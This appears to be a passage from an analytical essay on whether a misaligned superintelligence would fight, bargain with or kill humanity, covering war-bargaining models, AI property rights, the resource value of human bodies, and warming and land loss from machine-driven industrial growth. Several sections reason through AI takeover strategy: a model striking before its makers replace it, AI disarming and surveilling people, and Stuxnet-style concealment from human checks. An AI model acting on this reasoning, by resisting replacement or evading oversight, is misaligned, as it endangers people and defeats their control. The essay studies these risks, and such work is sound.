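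Private information can make the bargaining range disappear. Suppose the AI correctly puts its chance of winning at 90%, people put it at 60%, and each side would lose 0.05 of the value at stake by fighting. The AI will leave humans at most 0.15, but people expect 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 from fighting, so they reject the offer. A deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by less than the combined losses from fighting, a + h, which here equal 0.1.

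If the AI tried to prove its strength by showing that it could break into a military network, people would repair the weakness and the AI would lose that advantage. Announcing its strength would not help much either, because a weak AI would have good reason to make the same claim.

Goldstein thinks people and AI are especially likely to disagree about the odds of winning a war, because nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into those odds. He also expects many people to see AI as just a tool, and some leaders might put their own chance of victory at 100%. An AI's estimate may be more accurate, but it won't produce a deal if people don't believe it.

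The commitment problem is harder to solve because it can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose the resources available today are worth 1 and those that will become available later are worth 9. Each side has an even chance of winning a war today, but the AI's chance will rise to 90%. Whenever they fight, each side loses 5% of what is at stake. By fighting now, humans can expect 45% of 10, or 4.5. If they make peace, the AI can give them at most everything today, which is 1. Later it will leave them at most 15% of 9, or 1.35, because it could expect the other 85% by fighting. The total is 2.35, so humans do better by fighting now. The AI can anticipate this and may strike first.

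The AI would promise people a larger share of later resources to avoid this war, but they wouldn't believe it, because it could demand new terms once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that the inability to make a binding promise, not the growth in power itself, causes such a war. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies the same reasoning to countries, where one might attack a rival before the rival could build a superintelligence.

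Goldstein adds that some of the things people and AIs would most want to bargain over are sources of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch loses the means to enforce whatever people promised in return. If people let an AI improve itself, it may soon be strong enough to ignore its own promises. A compromise such as limited self-improvement would still shift power, though by less.

A war might be hard to limit once it had begun. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war, and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side that thinks its opponent will choose limited war with probability q expects 0.4q from limited war and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) from total war, so it should choose limited war only if q is at least 50%.

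Human enemies sometimes reach that level of confidence because they have similar things to lose. Each has cities and civilians, so each can spare the other's and expect the same in return. An AI may have no civilians to spare, and rivers and borders may not matter to it. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating similarities, even giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. That could make it easier to agree to limit a war, but it would also give a possible enemy a secure base.

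### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law to make peace more beneficial to both people and AIs. They argue that under present law, people and human-level AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The law treats an AI as its maker's property. If 40% of an AI's goals match its owner's and 80% of a replacement's would, the owner will want to replace it, which gives the AI a reason to resist.

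Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects the owner to shut it down. As AIs grew more capable, people could not credibly promise to respect a legal right not to be shut down, and such a right helps the AI only by taking something away from people. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other could not be enforced, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

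Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might give an AI computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. A court could enforce a deal of that size, and both sides would gain from it. The prospect of billions of such deals would give both sides a reason to avoid war, because whoever started one would lose all the later trade.

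In Fearon's model, lost trade is part of the cost of war. Suppose that, in the earlier example, war would cost the AI another 0.3 in lost trade. Its total cost rises from 0.05 to 0.35, and the largest share it would leave to humans rises from 0.15 to 0.45, even if it doesn't care about them.

Trade does require people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could have a comparative advantage even if AI were better at everything. If an AI is a thousand times better than people at research but only twice as good at inspecting buildings, it gains by paying people to inspect buildings while it does research. But this works only while the AI has more valuable work than its machines can do. If building another robot costs less than feeding an inspector, the AI will build the robot. Soares makes a similar objection in *But why would the AI kill us?*, using the example of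 horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car.

AI property rights give an AI more to lose from war, but they also help it acquire wealth, which makes it more likely to win. Whether the rights make people safer depends on which effect grows faster. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights are no panacea, and their main model is highly simplified, treating humanity as one player and AI as another. Trade also has a mixed record of preventing war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

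### What a settlement might leave people with

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, thinks a misaligned AI would more likely negotiate than fight, because both sides usually lose less by settling. He sees no good reason to expect hidden information, broken promises or indivisible goods to prevent a deal. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, assuming AI transforms the economy this century.

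He is probably right that people and AIs could divide most of what they both want. He is less convincing about promises, since the AI's power would probably keep growing after it signed, and no court could hold it to its word. Hidden information is also a problem mainly for people. A superintelligence might judge human strength quite accurately, but people would find it much harder to judge the AI's.

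Even if Barnett is right that the two sides would reach a deal, people might be much worse off than now. An AI that could wipe people out while losing little would have no selfish reason to offer them more than it would lose in a war plus what they could expect to win by fighting. Housing 8 billion people at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 per square kilometre, would take roughly 6 million square kilometres, or 4% of the world's land. Farming now uses about a third of all land. In the table, an AI with a 99% chance of winning would leave people a share of at most 2%, which would not be enough to support everyone now alive.

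The answer changes if the resources at stake are much larger than the Earth's. In the long run, even a tiny share of them might be generous. For example, 0.02% of the Sun's output would be about 400,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and people could live very well on it. The danger is greatest early on, when the Earth's resources are nearly all that anyone has and an AI in a hurry to expand would want them most.

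People could try to get better terms from the AI by keeping the power to destroy things it wants, perhaps with a mechanism that acts automatically if the AI breaks the deal. This would give the AI more to lose by attacking, but people would have to be willing to destroy things they also need, and a false alarm could be disastrous. The AI might also buy off only those who could harm it, such as a few governments, and offer everyone else nothing.

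If there are several powerful AIs, they may bargain mainly with one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. Such commitments could prevent a war between AIs, which would probably kill many people. But any agreement would include people only if some of the AIs wanted it to.

### Ordinary weapons might be enough

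Roko Mijic gives a different reply to the critique in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), arguing that a superintelligence would not need exotic technology because modest improvements in familiar weapons and much better strategy would be enough. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment while showing technicians normal readings. Mijic expects humanity's defeat to be similarly dull, with AI already running the systems that people use to check on it.

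He thinks critics overrate the state, as people once overrated the human brain. An AI would have to beat governments and armies, and after that, individuals would offer little resistance. He compares this to the fate of chimpanzees. People have killed about 80% of them in roughly a century without trying very hard, largely by destroying their habitat, and despite laws against killing them.

Mijic answers the objection that a takeover is impossible because molecular machines are impossible. His argument doesn't remove the drawbacks of using force, and he concedes a large one. He says the hard part of killing humanity would be automating the economy first. His scenario therefore starts with years in which people hand over industry and defence to AI, so the AI has gained most of what matters by other means before it uses weapons.

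One reader objected that this supports controlling weapons and factories instead of intelligence. Sotos similarly argues that an AI with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone, and that a connected AI is dangerous because of what it is connected to. If people have already built systems that could end civilisation, he says, a superintelligence doesn't need to invent any. He concludes that people should secure those systems first, which would also protect people from each other.

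Sotos tries to estimate how much danger a superintelligence would add. If 3,000 people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these people would shorten this by 28 days. But the result depends almost entirely on how dangerous the superintelligence is assumed to be. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which would cut the 231 years to about 13.

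Still, his practical advice doesn't depend on those numbers. Better locks on existing weapons would make it harder for both an AI and people to win easily. The locks would help less against weapons the AI invented, or if their owners had put the AI in charge of them.

### The next superintelligence

Even an AI that today's armies couldn't threaten might not leave humanity alone if, as Soares warns, people could build a rival superintelligence. This too is a commitment problem. People could promise never to build one, but the promise would have to bind every government and company for as long as the AI cared about its safety, and a single group could break it in secret.

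But the argument is a stronger reason to disarm people than to kill them. To build a superintelligence, people need advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide from an AI that controls the world. The AI could take over the chip factories and large data centres and leave farms and houses alone. Soares expects people to keep trying to get round any monitoring. Christiano, replying under the post, thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources, equivalent to about $100 of humanity's yearly income today.

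If Christiano is even roughly right, a well-established AI doesn't need to kill anyone to prevent a rival. The argument for killing people is much stronger during the takeover, when the AI may not control every data centre and another company may be months from building an equally capable system. At that stage, the AI doesn't yet have enough resources to spare a fraction of them for guarding people.

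Christiano adds that speed matters far more in a contest between AIs than it does for AI civilisation as a whole. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to that civilisation over the long run, but it could make one AI lose the war. Soares expects less of this kind of fighting because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. They disagree about how long the dangerous period would last, and nobody has good evidence on that.

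### Weaker and stronger attackers

A weaker AI needs force more than a stronger one does, but is less likely to succeed with it. Whether it should attack depends on what happens if it waits. Suppose its makers will replace it with probability s, leaving it with nothing, and that otherwise it eventually gets everything it wants, an outcome worth 1. Waiting is then worth 1 − s, while attacking is worth p − a, where p is its chance of winning and a is what it loses by attacking, whether or not it wins. If a is 0.05 and the risk of replacement is 20%, the AI should attack only if its chance of winning is above 85%. If the risk of replacement is 95%, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

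AI companies replace their models often, so a misaligned model might well conclude that it has little time to act. That makes a badly planned attack by a fairly weak AI more likely than the critique of force suggests. Such an attack could kill many people and still fail. It might then give everyone else the warning they needed, so an AI that expects later models to share its goals has one reason not to attack.

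An AI that depends on human workers, however, has a reason to keep most people alive. It might threaten people, or use force against a few of them, and keep the rest at work. The AIs with the strongest reason to kill on a large scale are therefore those that no longer need human workers but aren't yet sure they could control the people left alive. That stage could last for years if robots replace human workers well before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, but it might hardly exist if AI becomes that powerful first.

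Beyond that stage, an AI would rarely need to kill anyone to stay in power, because it could disarm and watch people with almost no effort. But killing them would also take little effort, so the difficulty of using force would no longer protect people much. Their survival would depend on whether the AI wanted them alive, and on whether it had a better use for their bodies or their planet.

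## What the atoms in human bodies are worth

Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could use people's atoms for something else, but he didn't say how much it would gain. The Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin has tried to work that out in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), an open letter with about 40 arguments for leaving people alive. One is that human bodies contain too little matter to be worth taking.

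### Turchin's calculation

Turchin had done the arithmetic in an earlier piece. He took 7.5 billion people at 70 kilograms each, which makes 5.25 × 10¹¹ kilograms. The planets together weigh about 2.6 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so the share of bodies is

5.25 × 10¹¹ / (2.6 × 10²⁷) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

An AI that took apart every planet and every person would get one part in five quadrillion of its material from the people. (Turchin's own summary gives a figure ten times too small.)

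People would need a space habitat to survive after the AI had dismantled the Earth, so he also estimated how much providing one would delay the AI. He assumed the habitat would weigh 1,000 times as much as its inhabitants, or 70 tonnes per person. For all of humanity, that comes to 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the planets' mass. If the AI needs a billion seconds, or about 30 years, to turn the planets into spacecraft, setting aside that much matter delays it by 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds. Copying people's minds into computers would take a millionth as much matter if, as he assumed, each computer weighs a thousandth as much as a body. It would also leave the bodies for the AI to use.

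Turchin noticed that even a delay of 0.2 milliseconds might matter to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible. Spacecraft that left that much later, at nearly the speed of light, would always be about 60 kilometres behind. (He says 150, but light travels only 60 kilometres in that time.) The AI would therefore lose a shell 60 kilometres thick around a sphere the size of the universe. With his round figures of 10²¹ light-milliseconds for the radius and 10²⁴ stars, the shell contains 3 × 0.2/10²¹ × 10²⁴, or about 600 stars, which is less than one part in 10²¹ of the total. The real loss would be smaller, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach, but it would still be large by ordinary standards.

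Soares assumes that the AI has not yet reached other stars, that it has machines that can do whatever it likes with atoms, that it wants only atoms and not energy or information, and that twice as much matter is twice as useful to it. The first assumption makes human bodies look more valuable than they would be to an AI that could also mine other stars. Leaving out energy could make them look less valuable, since Soares thinks energy is the main thing an AI would want from living things.

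The calculation also treats all atoms alike. Jupiter accounts for about 70% of the planets' mass and is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are little use to an AI that needs carbon. An AI that wanted steel paperclips would get little from human bodies, because an adult contains only about four grams of iron, enough for about four paperclips. All the iron in humanity weighs less than the steel the world produces in ten minutes.

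In the 2021 letter, Turchin instead compares people with the solid material of the inner Solar System, and allows 10 tonnes of habitat per person. People and their habitats would then use less than 10⁻¹¹ of the available matter. He calls this the price of human atoms, but nearly all of it is habitat.

### Carbon and energy

Carbon is a better measure than total mass, because both living things and Drexler's machines are largely made of it. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes), compared with 450 in plants and 550 in all living things. Human bodies therefore hold about 1/9,000 of the carbon in living things, roughly the same as termites. Turchin's weights would imply about twice as much, partly because he counts everyone as an adult, but the share would still be very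 small.

The best figure for the energy in a human body comes from a study of whether prehistoric cannibals ate people for nourishment. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* (Cole, 2017) calculates from chemical analyses of four men that a 66-kilogram man contains 143,771 kilocalories, or about 6 × 10⁸ joules. Eight billion such men would contain 4.8 × 10¹⁸ joules.

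According to NASA's *Earth's Energy Budget*, an average of 340 watts of sunlight falls on each square metre of the Earth. That is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts for the whole planet, so sunlight delivers as much energy as all human bodies contain in

4.8 × 10¹⁸ / (1.7 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 28 seconds.

The ground absorbs only 48% of that light, so at ground level it takes just under a minute. Both times are overestimates, because children and most women weigh less than 66 kilograms.

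Other stores of energy are also far larger. In *Human domination of the biosphere*, Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015) estimate that all living matter holds 19 zettajoules of chemical energy (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules), most of it in trees, and that recoverable fossil fuels hold somewhat under 40 zettajoules. The table shows that human bodies are a small share of each total.

| Compared with | Human bodies amount to |
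|---|---|
| Mass of the planets | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Mass of the Earth | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Carbon in all living things | 1 part in 9,000 |
| Energy in recoverable fossil fuels | 1 part in 8,000 |
| Energy in all living things | 1 part in 4,000 |
| One day's sunlight on the Earth | 1 part in 3,000 |

Human bodies make up a very small share of the material available to an AI that has only the Earth's surface, and a share more than a trillion times smaller for an AI that can take planets apart. Their value to an AI therefore depends mostly on what else it can reach, and ranges from very little to almost nothing.

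People also use far more energy than they contain. Schramski and colleagues put average consumption in 2013 at 74.6 billion joules per person, about 125 times the energy in an adult's body. An AI short of energy would gain much more by taking people's electricity and fuel than by burning their bodies, though losing that supply could also kill a great many people.

### The cost of collecting people

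To use any of this matter, the AI would have to collect it. Human bodies spread evenly over the world's land would come to about 3.5 grams per square metre. In his paper on machines that consume the biosphere, Freitas estimates that an average square metre of land holds about 10 kilograms of living matter. Even a city with 20,000 people per square kilometre has only about 1.3 kilograms of human body mass per square metre.

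Bodies are also mostly water. A 66-kilogram adult contains about 40 kilograms of it, and boiling that off would take about 10⁸ joules, or a sixth of the energy in the body. This would reduce the AI's energy gain but not eliminate it.

Other sources of carbon are much bigger. In Freitas's table, the air holds more than 500 gigatonnes, the oceans 38,000 and carbonate rocks about 10 million. A machine wouldn't have to chase any of these, and air would flow to it. But most of that carbon has already combined with oxygen, and separating it takes about as much energy as burning carbon releases. That is roughly 33 million joules per kilogram, or about 5 × 10⁸ joules for the 15 kilograms of carbon in an adult. The AI could keep a body's carbon to avoid this separation, or burn the body as fuel, but it couldn't gain fully from both, because burning combines the carbon with oxygen again. Either way,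 a body would save it about 6 × 10⁸ joules. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about $17.

The atoms in all human bodies are worth about $130 billion. That is a small fraction of the more than $2 trillion that governments spend on their armed forces each year, and those forces would be defending more than people. Cole makes a similar point about prehistoric hunters. People could fight, run and think, which made them much harder to hunt than small game, and a person provided far less food than a horse or a mammoth. He suggests that many cannibals had social or cultural motives rather than purely nutritional ones.

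The AI could lose more from the risk of failure than from the fighting itself. Suppose that taking people's bodies increases its resources by a share g, but also increases its chance of losing everything by r. Even if collecting the bodies took no resources, the AI would gain only if g were greater than r. For an AI that expects to win the planets, g is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so practically any added risk makes the attack a mistake. For an AI that expects to control only the carbon in living things, g is about 1 in 9,000, and an extra 0.1% chance of defeat would be about nine times as large. Turchin makes much the same argument to the AI he imagines as his reader, saying that being switched off would be a billion times worse for it than going without human atoms, and that trying to kill everyone would make people fight harder to switch it off.

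### Why a tiny gain might be enough

None of this protects people from an AI that has already won, because collecting their bodies would then involve almost no risk. Soares argues that an indifferent AI takes anything that yields more resources than collecting it uses, however much is available elsewhere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of land gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years, but Freitas's numbers agree with it: about 10⁸ joules for the living matter and at most 10⁷ for eight hours of sun. An adult's body contains as much energy as the plants on about six square metres.

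Within weeks, a solar panel would produce more energy than the one-off gain from burning the plants, but the AI could burn them first and then put up the panel. Soares thinks the extra energy would let it think or build slightly faster, and so reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them away.

The history of whaling gives his argument some support. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that whaling and other hunting cut the carbon in marine mammals from about 0.02 gigatonnes to 0.004. Even before that, marine mammals held only a third as much carbon as people do today. Though whales were a negligible share of the world's matter, hunters crossed oceans to catch them because each one was worth more than it cost to catch. But a whale provided tonnes of oil in one place, and whalers had fewer substitutes than a superintelligence would.

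Forests are a less direct example. Schramski and colleagues estimate that people have reduced the Earth's living matter by about 45% in the past 2,000 years, though they had no hostility toward trees. They did this mainly by changing how they used the land, so it is better evidence that indifference can destroy things that are in the way than that the atoms in those things are valuable.

Soares's argument also has a gap. An AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, but a machine collecting people can't build solar panels at the same time. As long as machines are scarce, the AI should use them where they gain the most, which would leave human bodies among the last things it harvests. If it can make as many machines as it likes, it no longer has to choose, and it would harvest nearly everything with a positive value.

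Yudkowsky argues more bluntly that the small numbers shouldn't reassure us. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares humanity with someone asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's light would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight, the same share that $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because he can afford to. By Turchin's estimate, a space habitat for everyone would be like asking him for only about three cents. Most people would give three cents to save a life, but only because they care about that life at least a little.

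Christiano thinks this is the real disagreement. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, so even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. He notes that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of what they have on many causes, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it safe altogether.

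Christiano is right about the arithmetic. If the AI is strictly indifferent to humans, Soares's conclusion follows once collecting people costs less than about $17 each. But the smaller the gain, the more complete the indifference has to be, and nobody has shown that training would produce an AI with no preference at all about humans.

### An AI with only the Earth's surface

Turchin makes an exception for what he calls a young AI, which has begun to improve itself but is not yet a superintelligence. It might be unable to reach asteroids or other planets, and organic matter could be its most convenient source of both carbon and energy. He takes this from Freitas, who points out that hardly any other natural material supplies both. Ordinary rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy.

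But coal and oil also supply both, and they lie in concentrated deposits that people have already mapped and begun to mine. If the young AI preferred living matter, it would find nearly all of it in plants. Crops alone contain about 10 gigatonnes of carbon, according to Bar-On and colleagues, more than 160 times as much as people do. So an early shortage of carbon would be a reason to take forests and fields, and people would starve long before the AI needed their bodies.

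A young AI would also be most at risk in a fight. To kill people for their atoms, an AI would have to be strong enough to collect them safely but still have too few resources to do anything better. Both could be true, for instance in the first weeks after a very sudden takeover, but probably not for long.

### Whether people are worth more alive

Turchin argues that people could be more useful to an AI alive than as raw material. They might do some work for it, at least at first. Each person also holds a great deal of information that would take few resources to keep and would be almost impossible to reconstruct. An AI might want that information to simulate human history and estimate how often civilisations arise and what kinds of alien AI it could meet in space. If it met one, it might be able to trade humans, or information about them, for something it wanted.

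These uses are speculative, but even a small chance of one could justify the few resources needed to keep humans in a habitat. Suppose that keeping everyone there takes 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the AI's resources, and that the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting a buyer who would pay the equivalent of a thousandth of those resources. The expected payment is 10⁻¹² of the AI's resources, five times what the habitat takes.

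One can invent such tiny probabilities for either side. There may also be a one-in-a-billion chance that the survivors ruin the AI's plans. Turchin answers that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later but can't undo killing them. That is a good reason for the AI to wait, but it doesn't justify his further claim that people are worth 1% of all the resources an AI could ever have, for which he gives no calculation.

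His argument is also a stronger reason to preserve information about people than to keep people alive. He estimates that a small group of humans would need a space base of a few thousand tonnes at most, while records of humanity would fit into a few milligrams of very advanced memory. He even asks an AI that has to kill everyone to freeze or scan their brains first. Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this is much of an answer to someone who asks why it wouldn't leave us alone. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that some arguments of this kind are reasons to keep some humans, but not nearly as many as there are now.

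An AI also probably would not need to hear these arguments from us. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler doubts that Turchin's letter would stop an AI from growing and using up whatever resources it came across. Turchin himself gives his letter about a 1% chance of making a dangerous AI safer.

### Atoms or time

A commenter on Turchin's original calculation called the atoms "obviously irrelevant" and thought the interesting estimate was how much time an AI would lose by sparing people. The commenter wanted separate estimates for scanning everyone's brain, moving everyone off the Earth, and leaving part or most of the planet habitable.

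Turchin replied that leaving the Earth alone might delay an AI's expansion into space by about a year, give or take a factor of ten. That is a guess, but a year is about 150 billion times as long as the 0.2 milliseconds in his calculation. Even if he is wrong by a factor of a million, an AI trying to expand quickly would have a far stronger reason to ruin the Earth than to take the atoms in human bodies.

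## Deaths as a by-product of industrial growth

An AI that expanded its industry quickly could kill people by heating the planet, taking the land that grows food, or blocking the sunlight, even if it never attacked them and had no use for their bodies. How likely this is depends on how fast and how large that industry would grow, and on whether the AI would accept a short delay to keep people alive.

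### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature, as in Freitas's calculation, so extra heat warms the planet until it radiates as much as it takes in.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate the warming. About 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth each year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The Earth reflects 30% of it and absorbs the rest, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. People use 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the Sun heats the Earth about 6,000 times as much as people do. For heat from human energy use to equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, energy use would have to grow about 600-fold, which takes a little over nine doublings.

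Absorbing 10% more power multiplies the planet's temperature by 1.1^(1/4), or about 1.024. The Earth radiates to space like a body at 255 kelvin, so the warming is 255 × 0.024, or about 6 °C. The actual warming would probably be greater, because melting ice leaves a darker surface and warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
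|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3 °C |
| 7 | 2% | 1.3 °C |
| 9 | 8% | 5 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 10 °C |
| 12 | 68% | 35 °C |

Most of the warming comes in the last few doublings. After seven doublings, waste heat would have warmed the planet about as much as greenhouse gases have so far. After three more, much of the planet would be too hot to live in. The oceans would delay this only a little, because heating their top 100 metres by one degree takes about 1.5 × 10²³ joules, and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would supply that in about five months.

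Waste heat currently hardly affects the global climate. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for greenhouse gases.

In *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the planet would reach the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, as AI's demand for electricity has recently, that would take 67 years. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and they expect it to match everything else only around 2050, so 67 years is too short unless the rest of the economy speeds up too. However, people would die long before the surface boiled, as a blog post about the paper points out.

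The heat an AI's industry adds depends on its power source. Coal, oil, nuclear fission and fusion release energy that was stored in fuel, so all of it is new heat. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost none, because that energy would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing more sunlight than the ground they cover, so they add very little on dark ground. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight, and a panel reflects 10% and turns 20% into electricity, then for every 100 joules of sunlight the site absorbs 25 joules more than before and supplies 20 joules of electricity. A nuclear plant gives off about 60 joules of heat to supply the same amount.

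If fusion works, fuel is unlikely to run out before the planet overheats. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater could release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, about 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans dry.

Coal would do its damage by warming the planet. If energy use doubled every year, the world's estimated coal would last about nine years, though nobody knows how to mine it that fast. Burning it all would add about 7,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, which now holds about 430. Carbon dioxide levels would double about four times, and at the usual estimate of 3 °C per doubling, the planet would eventually warm by about 12 °C. People would still have plenty of oxygen, since burning the coal would use up only about 3% of it.

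### How fast machines could build more machines

Nine doublings would take about 300 years if world energy use kept growing at its pace since 1964, just over 2% a year. The danger is that machines that can build more machines might double their numbers much faster, because they wouldn't have to wait for people to grow up and learn a trade.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the notes on gradual disempowerment, and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *The industrial explosion* (2025) for the research group Forethought. They estimated that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. They used the speed at which living things reproduce as an upper limit on how fast the economy could eventually grow, and a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. Another critic, David Manheim, thought they had underestimated how much AI could raise output just by directing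 human workers, since the best workers may be many times better than average.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the machines and buildings each one needs. If robots and computers do all the work, the limit on growth is how quickly this equipment can produce more of itself. He assumed no new technology beyond the robots and AI. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times, and each row adds another obstacle to those above it.

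| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with wartime shifts | Doubling time with no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Ordinary consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots make little difference to the result. If a robot costs $30,000 to build and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Factories and heavy machinery limit the speed of growth more. Binder also found that today's economy makes too few of these to grow at the maximum rate, and that the United States would need several years to shift its production toward them.

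Economists mostly expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that this amounts to predicting that AI will not automate everything, and his calculation doesn't show whether it will. Robot production is also starting from a very low level. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production of humanoids was doubling every six months, but production of ordinary robotic arms was doubling only every eight years.

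With better technology, at least the power supply could grow much faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film pinned to the ground with steel staples. It would last only a year, but in a fast-growing economy it would have powered the production of many more panels by then. He finds that such a system, including transmission lines, batteries and the factories that make everything, could double in ten days to a month. He doesn't claim that the rest of industry could keep up, since robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains.

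An economy that ran on fuel, started at today's energy use and doubled that use every year would cause 6 °C of warming from waste heat in about nine years. An AI that started with 1% of today's energy use would need nearly seven more doublings. People could probably see the machines spreading for years, but temperatures would rise little until near the end.

### Land and food

Binder thinks a fast-growing economy would run mainly on solar power, because fossil fuels are limited and nuclear plants take too long to build. If so, people would be more likely to lose their land than to overheat. By his figures, panels covering all the world's land would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is 300 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings away. Half the land would still be uncovered one doubling before that point.

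The known reserves of iodine and caesium, which his panels use, would run out sooner, when solar power reached about five times today's energy use. But seawater contains much more iodine, and another design could probably do without caesium.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story in which industrial growth causes people to starve, although nobody intends it. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become most of the world's workers, customers and voters. Farming then earns less than covering the same fields with solar panels, so food supplies shrink and people can no longer afford to eat. Pollution that harms people but not machines also fills the air and water in some places. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power. In the story, humanoid robots become common in 2027, which looks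 early given how much help robots still needed in late 2026.

It is economically plausible that solar panels would replace farms. A hectare of Binder's panels would deliver about 400 kilowatts on average, or 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, that is worth $35,000, while a hectare of wheat brings in less than $1,000. Panels don't replace farms today because they cost money and people need a limited amount of electricity, but an economy of machines could use far more.

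People could still outbid the machines if they had enough money. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, enough energy to feed 13 people for a year. To match the machines' bid of $35,000, each person would have to pay about $2,700 a year, or $7.40 a day, which is more than many people live on now. Owners of shares in AI companies could easily afford it. So in a market the poor might starve while the rich stayed well fed, unless governments taxed the machines or protected the farmland. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, almost everyone starves because people have lost both their incomes and their governments, and the argument depends mostly on that loss.

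### A gap for the sunlight

An AI could leave the Earth's surface alone and still take its sunlight, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. However small the Earth's share of that light is, an AI that wants energy and doesn't care about people does slightly better by taking it. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in response to the claim that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth's small share. In it, he compares expecting an AI to spare the Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.

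Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would absorb sunlight and give off most of its energy as infrared radiation, so the Earth might be dark but warmer than the frozen planet Soares describes. People would still lose their food, because plants can't grow on infrared.

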